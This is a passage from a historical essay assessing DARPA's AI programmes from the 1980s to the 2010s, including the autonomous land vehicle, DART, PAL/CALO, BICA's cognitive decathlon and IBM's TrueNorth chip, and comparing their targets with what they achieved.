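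Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the land vehicle near Denver. It was a large eight-wheeled machine with a video camera and a laser scanner that measured distances. The camera software looked for the edges of the road, and another program used them to plan a path.

In its first public demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at roughly 3 km/h, about 750 times as fast as the corridor robot. The comparison overstates the advance, because finding the edges of an empty road is simpler than avoiding obstacles. Still, the vehicle had driven itself outdoors on schedule.

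Later road tests were longer and faster. The engineers who wrote the vision software reported in 1988 that the vehicle had driven up to 4.5 km along a paved road in public demonstrations, at speeds of up to 10 km/h. But its performance varied with the light, and shadows or mud on the pavement could confuse the software.

Driving across country was much harder. In August 1987 a team from Hughes Research Laboratories used the vehicle for what it described as the first off-road drive guided by both a map and sensors. The vehicle covered about 600 metres at around 3 km/h, over ground with slopes, gullies, rocks and bushes. This was a real advance, but the speed was one-twentieth of that set in the plan, and the distance was a little over 1 per cent.

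DARPA ended the project in 1988. Roland and Shiman title part of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". A contractor that must perform in public on a fixed date has good reason to tune its software to one stretch of road, and little reason to replace it with a university's newer, less reliable program. Cooper's milestones gave Congress demonstrations to watch, but a successful run did not necessarily bring the vehicle closer to handling unfamiliar ground.

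Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project, which DARPA had funded alongside the land vehicle, kept testing self-driving vans and cars. In 1995 one of its cars steered itself for about 98 per cent of a trip across the United States, while researchers operated the accelerator and brakes. The car travelled at well above 60 km/h, though on highways.

### The cockpit and the fleet

Contractors tested the Pilot's Associate in flight simulators, but it never became the general-purpose assistant that DARPA had described. The plan had called for it to learn an individual pilot's preferences, understand speech over cockpit noise of up to 115 decibels, and exchange newly learned knowledge with other aircraft. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, say that it and the land vehicle "did not succeed" but prepared the way for later research. All three had worked in DARPA's computing office,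 so they had reason to look for a useful legacy, but the Pilot's Associate did have one in the similar assistant that the Army later developed for helicopter crews.

The naval system did better, partly because DARPA and the Navy already had an expert system aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* and could try new programs at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters with the people who would use them. One of these programs, FRESH, helped staff work out which ship could replace one that became unavailable. It used ship records and schedules rather than camera images, and a person checked its advice. FRESH was useful, but it was far from a system that could infer an enemy's intentions, simulate the battle and revise its own knowledge afterwards.

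### Schwartz's cuts

By the time Jack Schwartz took over the computing office in November 1987, both Cooper and Kahn had left. Schwartz was a mathematician from New York University and a known AI sceptic. He had argued that expert systems owed their successes to narrow subjects and clever programming, and that researchers had found few principles that would carry over from one subject to another. If he was right, building more working expert systems would not bring DARPA closer to machine intelligence.

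He also said that DARPA should "surf" rather than "dog paddle", meaning that it should wait for a technology that was about to advance quickly and invest in that. He did not think AI was the next wave, and the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that he cut its funding "deeply and brutally".

People inside the programme instead blamed its disappointments on poor integration, organisation and communication, which would mean that DARPA had managed the work badly rather than chosen the wrong field. They had some evidence for this. According to *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, managers tried at least eight times to impose a management scheme. Congress's 1985 deficit-reduction law also disrupted the budget. A researcher whose funding and instructions kept changing could fairly say that nobody had tested the original plan.

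Schwartz's criticism of expert systems has held up well. Better management might have produced more programs like FRESH, but each subject would still have needed its own set of rules. His rule for choosing investments is harder to defend, because a funder that waits for visible progress depends on somebody else to pay for the research that precedes it. When such progress eventually came, it was in AI, through neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

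### Did DART repay the investment?

Supporters of DARPA's AI spending often point to DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which grew out of this work. Military planners used it during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 to schedule the movement of people and equipment. A plan might involve tens of thousands of items with different origins, routes and deadlines, so a delay at one port could affect much of the plan. DART helped planners find conflicts and revise a plan in hours rather than the weeks older methods had taken.

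The best-known claim is that this one program more than repaid DARPA's 30 years of investment in AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeat it in their standard AI textbook and attribute it to DARPA, but give no figures for the savings or the investment. According to other accounts, the savings had matched the investment by 1995, which is different from saying that the Gulf War alone repaid it.

Checking either version would require choices about how to count costs and savings. Consumer prices in 1991 were about four and a half times those in 1963, so adding up old budgets in their original dollars would greatly understate the cost, and charging interest would raise it further. It is also unclear which spending counts as AI, since Strategic Computing alone cost about $1 billion, but much of that went on chips, networks and computers. The savings depend on what planners would have done without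 DART, and on how much of the improvement came from AI methods rather than from better databases and displays.

The claim could still be true, because moving an army is so expensive that a small improvement can save a very large sum. But it came from the agency that had spent the money, and without the calculations, it is better evidence that DART was useful than that DART had repaid 30 years of spending on AI research. It is also weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence, since DART could only schedule transport.

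### The plan as a forecast

War on the Rocks later judged that the programme had over-promised and under-delivered. Roland and Shiman agree that it never achieved machine intelligence, but credit it with some remarkable technical successes. The results on individual targets support both views.

| Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to each speaker | 1988 | Met on time. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx could do this for speakers it had never heard |
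| Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, any speaker | 1992 | Roughly met by the mid-1990s for newspaper text read aloud, with about 15 per cent of words wrong |
| A computer with 1,000 processors | 1987, in Kahn's draft | Exceeded in number by 1986. The Connection Machine had up to 65,536, though each was very simple |
| A trillion operations per second | About 1990 | Reached in late 1996 by a room-sized supercomputer for scientific calculation |
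| A vehicle crossing country at up to 60 km/h | Early 1990s | Not met. Robots completed a long desert course in 2005 |

The 1971 panel had specified an error rate, but DARPA's list of speech objectives gave none. Whether the second speech target was met on time therefore depends on how many errors one allows.

Speech recognition and autonomous driving both advanced through methods that had little or no place in the plan. Sphinx, a speech recognition system, used hidden Markov models, whose probabilities came from recordings rather than from rules written by a phonetics expert. The advance in driving came from the Grand Challenge, a DARPA desert race over more than 130 miles of trails. No vehicle lasted 30 minutes in 2004, but five finished a year later. In his contribution to *DARPA's Impact on AI*, Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning Stanford team, gives much of the credit to machine learning.

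Computers did not become much faster between those two races, so speed cannot explain the change. Stanford's car had six 1.6-gigahertz processors, which together ran very roughly ten billion instructions per second. That is at the bottom of the range DARPA gave in 1983 for the land vehicle's vision system. The comparison is generous to DARPA's planners, because the race organisers supplied the route as a list of satellite-navigation coordinates, while the 1983 vehicle was supposed to plan its own. Still, DARPA's estimate of the computing power needed was fairly good. It was wrong about how soon it could fit that power into a vehicle, and its more serious mistake was to treat speed as the main thing missing.

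The same mistake affected the expert systems. DARPA wanted them to grow to 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 per second. Faster hardware would help with speed, but people still had to write the rules. The planners knew that drawing knowledge out of experts was the slowest part of the work, and they proposed to automate it. That was an unsolved AI problem, which Kahn had put among the least ripe in 1982. So the plan for expert systems relied on a breakthrough in machine learning but gave learning far less prominence than rules.

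*ARPA and SCI*, another review of the history, suggests that many of the goals were premature, perhaps because of bottlenecks that no programme could have overcome. The later results fit that explanation better than they fit bad management alone. The speech work, which had annual tests and a method that improved with more data, came close to its schedule. The vehicle project, despite a large budget and a clear goal, had to wait for better sensors, smaller computers and software that could learn.

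Before the ten years were over, DARPA's managers kept the parts that were working, mainly parallel computers and networks, and moved them into a government-wide programme for high-performance computing. Its goals were a list of "grand challenges" instead of machine intelligence. This was a sound decision for computer hardware, since parallel machines became the standard way to build supercomputers. It is harder to assess as a judgement about AI, because the managers dropped the goal of machine intelligence without giving a new date for reaching it.

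## DARPA's tests of human-level cognition, 2002–2008

After giving up machine intelligence as a goal, DARPA spent most of the 1990s funding its parts. Researchers in vision, language, planning and machine learning worked on separate problems, and their fields grew apart. In 2002 the agency's computing office began an initiative to put the parts back together. Ron Brachman, who directed the office until 2005, specialised in how programs store and use knowledge. Nextgov's *DARPA aims for machine cognition* (2004) quotes his complaint that computers were "creatures of ignorance" and describes his office's hope of building an assistant that could learn from experience.

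### The case for whole systems

Brachman and two colleagues later explained the reasoning in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, using the example of someone assembling a desk, who has to recognise boards and screws, follow instructions, use tools and check that each step has worked. Noticing that a drawer is upside down takes both eyesight and some knowledge of what a drawer is for. They argue that improving each ability separately and then connecting the results will not produce a machine that can assemble the desk, because the abilities depend on one another throughout the task.

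DARPA had already seen such a failure in the Pilot's Associate, the cockpit assistant of the 1980s. Lockheed's version combined five expert systems. Its engineers had made sure that the five could exchange information correctly, but when the systems ran together, each followed its own strategy and the pilot got conflicting advice. The team then had to add a shared record of goals and plans to coordinate the systems.

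The agency planned to spend heavily on the new approach. *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005), part of DARPA's budget request, lists $149.8 million for cognitive computing in fiscal 2005 and $200.8 million in 2006, rising to $309.2 million in 2011. The seven-year total is about $1.74 billion, compared with roughly $1 billion over ten years for Strategic Computing, with neither figure adjusted for inflation. Congress could change these plans every year, but they show that in early 2005 DARPA judged the field ready for much more money.

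### A chart of 38 capabilities

The office needed a way to recognise progress towards human-level cognition, so it commissioned a framework from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the Department of Defense. *Integrated Cognition* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2004) describes DARPA's proposed programme. A system would first show the learning and reasoning of a five-year-old child, though without a child's experience, and would move on to harder problems of military interest in years three and four. DARPA therefore hoped to reach the level of a five-year-old within about two years. This is close to a judgement about when machines would reach that level, but it was a programme target, and the document gives no argument that it was achievable in that time.

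The framework divides human cognition into six dimensions, which together contain 38 capabilities. Each row below starts with the capabilities Rolfe and Haugh thought easiest, though they admit the order is sometimes debatable.

| Dimension | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Levels of mind | Instinct, learned reactions, deliberation, reflection, self-reflection, self-consciousness |
| Unification (how the system combines its parts to produce behaviour) | Reactive, planning, goal-driven, understanding, creativity, consciousness |
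| Learning strategies | Rote, stimulus and response, learning from mistakes, instruction, conversation, exploration and discovery |
| Reasoning domains | Time, space, causality, resources, common sense, preferences, purposes and taboos |
| Reasoning mechanisms | Deduction, reasoning with exceptions, probability, generalisation, explanation, analogy |
| Knowledge | Facts about meaning, remembered episodes, concepts, components, relations, stories, lessons |

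The levels of mind come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who illustrated them with a woman called Joan crossing a road. Joan hears a sound and instinctively turns her head. She has learned to react to fast cars. She is deliberating about what to say at a meeting. Later she reflects on her decision to run across. She then concludes that she should have remembered her injured knee, which requires some model of herself. Finally she wonders what her friends would have thought of her.

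The institute used the framework to assess 15 cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind in software, combining memory, reasoning, learning and action. Six of the 15 were established systems with regular users, while the other nine were newer and their designers had not yet built everything they described.

Soar was one of the established systems. John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell designed it as a general theory of thinking. Its knowledge consists of if–then rules. On each cycle Soar fills in its description of the situation, considers possible next steps, selects one and carries it out. Laird and Robert Wray of Soar Technology, a company that applied the system commercially, supplied the ratings in discussions with the institute. As Rolfe and Haugh (2018), in *Framework for Assessing AI Systems’ Cognitive Architectures*, explain, each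 capability could get one of three marks:

- the core architecture already had it;
- somebody had demonstrated it by extending the core;
- it looked possible with further investment.

Reasoning about resources, such as the fuel for a journey, illustrates the method, though this example does not report Soar's actual mark. Soar's cycle already chooses between possible next steps, but nothing in it concerns fuel. A programmer would have to write rules for how much fuel each leg of the journey burns and what to do when the tank runs low. The capability would count as an extension if somebody had already written those rules; otherwise, the developers could still mark it as possible.

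Rolfe and Haugh found that Soar needed a lot of this extra programming for anything outside its core. So did ACT-R, a Carnegie Mellon architecture whose rules respond to patterns in a set of short-term stores. Across the survey, the systems' core abilities were mostly the easier ones. Most systems could refine the knowledge their programmers had given them but could not learn in more ambitious ways, and they were weak at reflecting on their own reasoning.

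These general findings are believable, partly because they are unflattering even though the survey relied on the systems' own developers. The individual marks are less informative. A programmer with enough time can extend almost any rule-based system, so it is hard to see what would not qualify for the third mark. In a later version of the survey, also called *Integrated Cognition*, Rolfe and Haugh (2017) add that they did not assess the degree of support. A program that could draw one conclusion from two premises might therefore get the same mark for deduction as one that could prove difficult theorems.

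The chart also does not show whether capabilities work together, which was the problem Lockheed met. All five of Lockheed's expert systems would have earned their marks despite this problem. The chart has a mark for each of its 38 capabilities but none for the 703 pairs they form. A robot could have marks for both spatial reasoning and common sense and still be unable to use common sense about what is in front of it.

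Rolfe and Haugh's later work makes this weakness clearer. In 2017 they inferred that a "standard model of the mind", an outline of what Soar, ACT-R and similar designs have in common, could give some support to most, if not all, of the 38 capabilities. In 2018 they wrote that research had yet to produce a computer with the intelligence of a five-year-old. If both statements are right, a design can give some support to most of the capabilities on the chart and still be far from what the chart was meant to measure.

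DARPA also wanted an example of how to build a complete system, and Barbara Yoon, the office's deputy director, asked Rolfe for one. He and Haugh started from Brachman's diagram of reactive, deliberative and reflective processes. They added levels to match Minsky's six and described 61 functional packages, such as types of reasoning and support for conversation. The design was partly meant to let DARPA divide the work among contractors. But Brachman himself argued that the difficulty lay in how the pieces depended on each other, and a contractor working on one package would see very little of those dependencies.

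### The assistant that had to learn

The office's largest cognitive programme, the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), was based on a job rather than a list of capabilities. DARPA launched it in 2003 to produce software that could do some of the work of an executive assistant. The software would manage email, arrange meetings, prepare documents and anticipate what its user needed next. *Cognitive Systems*, which sets out the vision behind such work, also describes a "commander's associate" that would relieve an officer of administrative work.

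Carnegie Mellon initially led one team, whose system was called RADAR. The non-profit laboratory SRI led the other, whose system was called CALO, short for Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organizes. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, writes in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities worked on it. Some did basic research on machine learning, language or reasoning, others combined the best results into one assistant, and a third group adapted the assistant for military commanders.

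Popular histories of Siri usually put the cost of PAL at about $150 million over five years, or $30 million a year. This is plausible, because DARPA's budget sheet lists $81.8 million in 2005 for a wider category, "Learning, Reasoning, and Integrated Cognitive Systems", and PAL would have taken a little over a third of that.

DARPA wanted CALO to learn "in the wild", meaning from ordinary use, without programmers preparing it for particular tasks. That created a measurement problem. If CALO scheduled a meeting well, it might have learned how its user liked to arrange meetings, or a programmer might have written a good scheduling rule. The yearly go/no-go tests dealt with this by measuring how much the whole system's performance improved after a week of learning:

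learning score = performance after the week − performance before it

PAL's test measured how much CALO's score rose over a week. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CALO scored 40 before the week and 55 after it. If a programmer then added a rule worth 20 points, the scores would become 60 and 75, but the gain would still be 15. The rule would make CALO more useful without helping it pass. In 1976 DARPA's speech evaluators had measured how well Harpy performed on the day, regardless of how it did so. PAL's test was therefore closer to what people usually mean by intelligence.

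The subtraction does not completely remove the effect of hand-coding. A programmer could build in nearly all of a lesson and leave the system to learn the rest during the week. For example, the programmer could write the whole procedure for getting a document approved except the manager's name, and the system would gain points by learning that name. A team could also increase its gain by starting with a weaker system, while a team whose assistant was already very good would have less room to improve.

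Brachman and his colleagues say that preparing for the tests was "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive", though the pressure also led to new insights. They give no scores, which is a serious omission in an account of a programme built around a numerical test. The finished CALO could manage information and tasks and follow meetings. Some members of the project used it every day, which is encouraging but a much weaker test than a week of use by people outside the project.

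Cheyer was one of those daily users. His work led to a lighter version for Microsoft Office and to a toolkit called Active Ontologies, which made it easier to combine different services into one assistant. SRI set up a company, Siri, to sell a phone assistant built on the toolkit. Apple bought Siri a few weeks after the app came out and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in 2011.

PAL led to Siri, but Siri is weak evidence that PAL achieved its aim. PAL mainly contributed a way of connecting services, plus the experience of the people who had built CALO. Siri on the iPhone could not learn an office job by watching somebody do it, an ability DARPA had tested every year. Brachman and his colleagues say that the research went well beyond the commercial version. Cheyer says that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA. He was in a good position to know how Siri began, but not whether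 another company would have built something similar a few years later.

### Designs based on the brain

In 2005 the same office started a second, more speculative programme, Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA). David Gunning managed both BICA and PAL. In the BICA solicitation, quoted in the blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009), the office requested theories and designs based on psychology and neuroscience. A later phase was to produce models that could eventually "approach human cognitive performance in a wide range of situations". An appendix listed about 400 functions of the human brain, including imprinting, learning tastes and frustration.

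People in the programme disagreed about its goal. In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* (2006), Randall O'Reilly, a University of Colorado psychologist who led one of the teams, said the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". In the same article, Gunning said the goal was to build systems for specific applications that could learn something in one situation and use it in a similar one, not a general system that thinks like a person.

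Gunning also made a public forecast, which is rare for a programme manager. He thought that a computer with full human intelligence was "very far" away, but he was "very confident" that within five years researchers would have models dramatically more like human cognition than those of 2006. O'Reilly thought that any timetable was highly uncertain. He said that pessimists' estimates ran to hundreds of years, but he expected major progress in five to ten years from joining existing models of brain areas. After that, he said, people could make a better estimate.

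The first phase ran from autumn 2005 to autumn 2006 and paid eight teams to produce designs. One of these, described in George Mason University's *BICA Project*, would combine a rule-based system with neural networks that work as maps for finding memories. At its centre would be a "self", which the team defined as the system's basic beliefs about itself. According to Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007), the University of Maryland's team wanted an agent with many of the abilities of a child, and kept its surroundings simple so that the researchers could concentrate on joining the components.

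DARPA had not yet required any of these designs to perform a task. It planned to build and evaluate them over the next four to five years, so it needed tests.

### The cognitive decathlon

DARPA had been looking for a cognitive equivalent of its desert race for some time. At a workshop in January 2005, it gave participants a report from MITRE, a non-profit adviser to the government, on why earlier proposals had failed. *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon* (Simpson and Twardy, 2008) lists the report's criteria. A good challenge should be easy to measure, hard to win with tricks or sheer computing power, ambitious but not unrealistic, and interesting to the public. It should also show which abilities a failed system lacked. A desert race meets most of these criteria easily, since anyone can see whether a car has finished, but it is not obvious what would count as completing a test of cognition.

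BICA planned to evaluate systems with complex "challenge scenarios" that needed many abilities at once, an assessment of "biovalidity" (how closely a system resembled the brain), and a set of smaller tasks that tested separate skills. The psychologist Shane Mueller describes the smaller tasks, called the "cognitive decathlon", in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008). The name came from a proposal of the early 1990s, and Mueller's version had 23 events.

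| Group | Events | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 4 | Say whether two objects are the same, including when they differ only in size or when one has been turned round; compare two moving scenes |
| Search and navigation | 5 | Spot a target; reach it past obstacles; visit several targets efficiently; search hiding places; learn which places are most likely to hide the target |
| Manual control | 5 | Copy hand movements; handle objects with one hand, then two; copy how somebody operates a device; achieve the same goal without seeing the controls used |
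| Knowledge | 2 | Remember whether it has seen an arrangement of objects in this room; learn a category from examples |
| Language | 5 | Learn nouns, adjectives, prepositions, verbs, and verbs such as "chase" where it matters who does what to whom |
| Motor control | 2 | Move its eyes and aim its hand much as people do |

The agent would be a robot or a character in a realistic virtual world. The standard was a typical two-year-old, who can use 50 or more words, throw a ball and find hidden objects. The institute's framework had aimed at a five-year-old. Mueller intended one agent to be able to complete every event within five years, using the technology then available. The easier events would come first.

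The scoring had two levels. At first an agent had to show competence by doing the task at least as well as the human standard. Later it also had to reproduce the main patterns in human performance, including people's mistakes. In the event with several targets, a competent agent would visit all of them. A human-like agent should also match people's routes, which are about 5 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and their solution time, which grows in proportion to the number of targets. Checking every possible order would take far longer, because ten targets can be visited in about 3.6 million orders and twenty in more than two billion billion. In the hiding-place event, a human-like agent should sometimes look in the same box twice, as people do.

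The aiming test uses Fitts's law, under which the time a person needs to reach a target grows with the logarithm of the target's distance divided by its width. If the target is twice as far away and twice as wide, the time should stay about the same, so a robot arm that moves at a constant speed would fail.

Mueller had good reasons for scoring errors. An agent that stands in for a human opponent in training should fail as a human would, and similar mistakes might indicate a similar design. But agreement with human data is not strong evidence of a human-like method. Simple programs that start with any route and repeatedly improve short sections of it also come within roughly 5 per cent of the best route, but they don't work like human vision. The second level of scoring also mixes two aims, since an agent that never searched the same box twice would be better at the task but would lose marks.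 Penalising it makes sense in a programme about copying the brain, but less sense for measuring intelligence in general.

The toddler standard is also a little misleading, because for some events nobody could look up how well a two-year-old would do. Mueller based the event with uncertain hiding places on a gambling task from research on brain damage, and the data on efficient routes presumably came from adults.

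In some ways the decathlon was a clear improvement on the institute's chart, because it required a system to do things and outsiders could score the results. Mueller wanted to prevent teams from combining separate programs for each event, so the programme also had challenge scenarios. But this put the main protection against such combinations outside the decathlon, in the part of the test that was hardest to specify and score.

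### Which abilities should a test cover?

Simpson and Twardy liked the idea of a decathlon but thought its events needed a better basis. They wanted to use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a widely used account of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the model by giving many different tests to many people and finding which scores rise and fall together. It includes ten broad abilities, among them reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, visual processing and short-term memory. On this view, a sound test needs at least two different tasks for each ability, and each task should depend on as few other abilities as possible.

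The researchers then labelled the 23 events with the abilities that each seemed to measure. By their labels, 14 events involve visual processing and 11 involve long-term memory, but only two involve reasoning about new problems. None involves reading and writing, arithmetic or reaction speed. Some events draw on four or five abilities at once, so if an agent failed, the researchers would not know why.

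The shortage of reasoning tasks is a gap, since reasoning about new problems is close to what most people mean by intelligence. The other omissions matter less. Two-year-olds can't read or do arithmetic, so a test that takes a toddler as its standard shouldn't test them on either. Computers also do both easily. Simpson and Twardy mention a program of only 960 lines that got average human scores on several IQ tests, though it did badly on three others. They also recognise that standard tests rely too much on memory and attention.

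A deeper problem with using the model for machines is that it describes how abilities vary together among people, whose brains are all built in much the same way. A person who does well on one test of reasoning will probably do well on another, so psychologists can learn a lot from two short tasks. A program might have been written for exactly those two tasks and fail at a third, and the human data cannot rule this out. Simpson and Twardy partly recognise this when they suggest that organisers might have to bar some systems because of their design. But if judges have to inspect a system's design, they can no longer decide from its score alone whether it is intelligent.

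### Why did DARPA cancel the building phase?

Nobody ever ran the decathlon. In March 2007 the Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, reported that DARPA had cancelled the programme. Kurzweil Library's *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (2007), a short notice of the story, reports that O'Reilly compared the effort to the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Other summaries from that week put the design phase at $9.5 million and the planned building phase at $50 million to $100 million. They added that DARPA had declined to explain its decision, and that neuroscientists in the programme knew only that it had been cancelled.

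In August 2007 Route Fifty reported that the second phase was under way and that DARPA was seeking proposals for it. This was probably a mistake based on older plans, because Mueller, who had worked on the programme, wrote the next year that later phases "were not funded", though he did not say why.

The usual explanation is that DARPA thought the programme was too ambitious. This can be traced to speculation in press coverage from March 2007, when the agency was refusing to comment, and several later accounts repeat it without adding evidence. The blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* takes it from an encyclopedia entry that says only that this was "reportedly" the reason. The post then concludes that the whole idea had turned out to be unfeasible, without citing anyone who made the decision.

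The explanation is still plausible, because a list of 400 brain functions is far too long for a five-year programme. But ambition alone rarely stops DARPA. The same blog post describes a newer DARPA programme, Physical Intelligence, which aimed to demonstrate "the first intelligence engineered from first principles", a goal that was, if anything, more ambitious.

Two anonymous readers of the blog offered a different explanation, remembering the programme as a fight over money between researchers with large egos. They may have taken part, but nobody can check. Even if they were right about the atmosphere, competition for a contract worth up to $100 million is normal and would not by itself make a funder withdraw.

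Changes of staff or priorities could also have mattered. Brachman, who had started the cognitive initiative, left the agency in 2005 and so was no longer there to defend its most speculative part. No direct evidence supports this explanation either.

### A judgement about general intelligence?

BICA's design phase produced no system that could be run, so DARPA did not cancel the program for failing a test. The decision was at most a readiness judgement that these designs did not yet justify spending $50 million or more, rather than a target judgement.

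The end of BICA is hard to read as a wider verdict on general intelligence. Gunning had already said that general human-like intelligence was very far off while he was running the programme and planning its second phase, so that belief had not stopped DARPA from starting BICA. PAL, which had the same manager and some of the same aims, continued. If DARPA's leaders had lost faith in machines that learn and reason, they would have had more reason to cut PAL first, because it cost more.

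PAL had one clear advantage over BICA, a score it could report every year. CALO might improve only slightly in a week, but a manager could report the improvement and ask for more the next time. BICA would have struggled to produce an equally useful milestone. Its early events, such as telling two objects apart, were within reach, but a narrow vision program could pass them without a biologically inspired design. The later events would have been better tests of a general system. To copy somebody's goal without seeing which buttons they pressed, an agent has to work out what the person was trying to do. It was optimistic to expect this within five years from a system that also had to see, walk, handle objects and learn language, and if managers had used these later events as milestones, the programme would probably have ended.

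This explanation fits what DARPA did and how the agency normally works. But no official gave it as the reason, so it is an inference, no better documented than the claim about ambition.

The cancellation also made Gunning's five-year forecast hard to assess, because DARPA withdrew the money meant to produce the dramatically more human-like models he had predicted by about 2011. Later programmes took up smaller parts of BICA's work. DARPA moved on to brain-like chips, and a decade later used infants' abilities as the standard for tests of common sense. IARPA's *ICArUS* again funded models whose structure closely followed the human brain, but only for sensemaking, which means finding patterns in incomplete data and inferring what caused them.

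## Brain-like chips and brain mapping: SyNAPSE and MICrONS

In April 2008, about a year after it cancelled BICA, DARPA asked for proposals to build electronics that worked more like a brain. The programme, SyNAPSE, stood for Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics. Neuromorphic hardware copies some features of nervous tissue, and "plastic" means that its connections change with experience. Modha (2008), in *SyNAPSE*, quotes DARPA's view that programmable machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex real-world surroundings. DARPA blamed both the hardware and the need for people to write algorithms, and it wanted to "break the programmable machine paradigm".

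In 2016 IARPA's MICrONS programme began funding a detailed map of a tiny piece of mouse brain, hoping to find better learning algorithms. MICrONS and SyNAPSE both funded possible foundations for an intelligent machine, so a team could do what its funder had asked without showing that its work would help build one.

Three groups competed in SyNAPSE: IBM, Hewlett-Packard and HRL Laboratories, which had also taken part in BICA. By 2011, DARPA had awarded IBM and HRL about $76 million in total. Data Center Dynamics' *US Air Force, IBM unveil world's largest neuromorphic digital synaptic supercomputer* puts the programme's cost at only $53.5 million, which probably covers IBM alone.

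### Spikes, and memory beside the arithmetic

A neuron in the brain receives signals through synapses, its connections with other neurons. When enough signals arrive close together, it sends out a brief pulse called a spike. A neuromorphic chip can imitate this with a running total for each neuron:

new total = old total + weights of the synapses that have just received a spike − a small leak

If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the total returns to zero. Suppose the threshold is 10, the leak is 1, and two inputs have weights of 6 and 5. If both inputs spike in the same step, the total reaches 10 and the neuron fires. If the second spikes one step after the first, the total goes to 5 and then to 9, so the neuron does not fire.

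In most artificial neural networks, each unit passes on a number at every step, and the processor usually does a multiplication for every connection, however little it contributes. In a spiking design, an input that doesn't fire requires no computation.

The second saving comes from storing the chip's weights close to where they are used. R&D World explains that ordinary computers separate the processor from the memory, while the brain mixes very simple processors and memory together. Moving a number along a longer wire takes more energy, and fetching a weight from a separate memory chip can use a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. TrueNorth, the chip IBM finished in 2014, has 4,096 small cores, each holding 256 neurons and the 65,536 synapses that feed them. The weights needed to process a spike are therefore already in the core it enters.

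Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's team, reported in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014) that the TrueNorth chip used 70 milliwatts and performed 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt. If both figures describe the same workload, that is about 3.2 billion operations per second, or 12 for each synapse. TrueNorth updates itself a thousand times a second, so a typical synapse would do nothing in about 99 per cent of updates. The design depends on this inactivity to save power, and a task that kept most of the neurons busy would lose much of the saving.

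DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) reports that TrueNorth used about a hundredth of the energy of conventional systems on pattern-recognition tests. That is a large improvement, but far short of the factor of a million or more in the solicitation. Modha's post has a comparison closer to the original claim. He estimates that a conventional computer would need 12 gigawatts to simulate a network with as many synapses as a human brain in real time, while a brain uses 20 watts. The ratio is 600 million, but it is based on the power the computer would need to imitate the brain's parts one by one. A person working through a pocket calculator's circuits by hand would look just as inefficient. DARPA's factor of 100 is more informative because both machines were doing the same job.

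### TrueNorth against the final targets

The long-term goal was a system with ten billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses that used one kilowatt and took up less than two litres, according to IBM Research's *IBM's first cognitive computing chips mimic functions of the brain* (2011). The synapse target was based on the human brain. Wong, Preissl and colleagues' *10^14* (2012) cites estimates of 60 trillion and 240 trillion synapses in the human brain.

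| Measure | Final target | One TrueNorth chip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10 billion | 1 million | 10,000 times too few |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 256 million | About 390,000 times too few |
| Power | 1 kW | 0.07 W | Within the limit, but enough chips to reach the synapse target would use about 27 kW |
| Volume | Under 2 litres | About 3.5 cm² in area | Enough chips to reach the synapse target would fit only if each were about 0.015 mm thick |

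(The area follows from Modha's figures for total power and power per square centimetre. Silicon chips are normally several tenths of a millimetre thick.)

The gap in synapses is about 40 times as large as the gap in neurons, because the target allowed 10,000 synapses per neuron and TrueNorth has 256. With 10,000 chips, IBM could have matched the target neuron count using only 700 watts, and would have appeared to succeed on two of the four measures.

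Even the 27 kilowatts is too low, because chips also need boards, power supplies and links to one another. Modha planned a rack of 4,096 chips that would use about 4 kilowatts, roughly 14 times what the chips alone consume. Reaching the synapse target would take about 95 such racks and 380 kilowatts. The Air Force later bought a smaller system with 64 million neurons and 16 billion synapses, about one six-thousandth of the synapse target. It used 40 watts and took up seven inches of height in a server rack. If it was 60 centimetres deep, its volume was about 50 litres, 25 times the limit.

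Judged against DARPA's target, IBM's contract was still a clear success. Modha writes that the chip met DARPA's metric of a one-million-neuron processor, and that IBM had committed to only 1,024 cores before deciding in 2011 to build four times as many.

But the metric did not cover learning. In 2008 DARPA had wanted machines that would automatically learn the important features of their surroundings, and in 2011 IBM Research promised computers that would learn from experience instead of relying on conventional programming. TrueNorth came with a new programming language, and Modha said the team hoped to add on-chip learning. The chip had a million neurons but could not yet learn, which was the ability that "adaptive" and "plastic" in the project's name referred to.

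Gill Pratt, the programme manager by then, recommended the chip for drones, robots and soldiers who carry heavy batteries. He did not claim in DARPA's announcement that the chip had brought general intelligence closer.

### The cat-scale simulation

IBM had also used supercomputers to simulate large networks before it had chips to run them. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) described simulations with about a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, which IBM compared in size to a cat's cortex. The simulations ran on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, and effectively filled the memory. That is about 14 bytes per synapse, enough for a handful of small numbers, so the model of a synapse had to be very simple.

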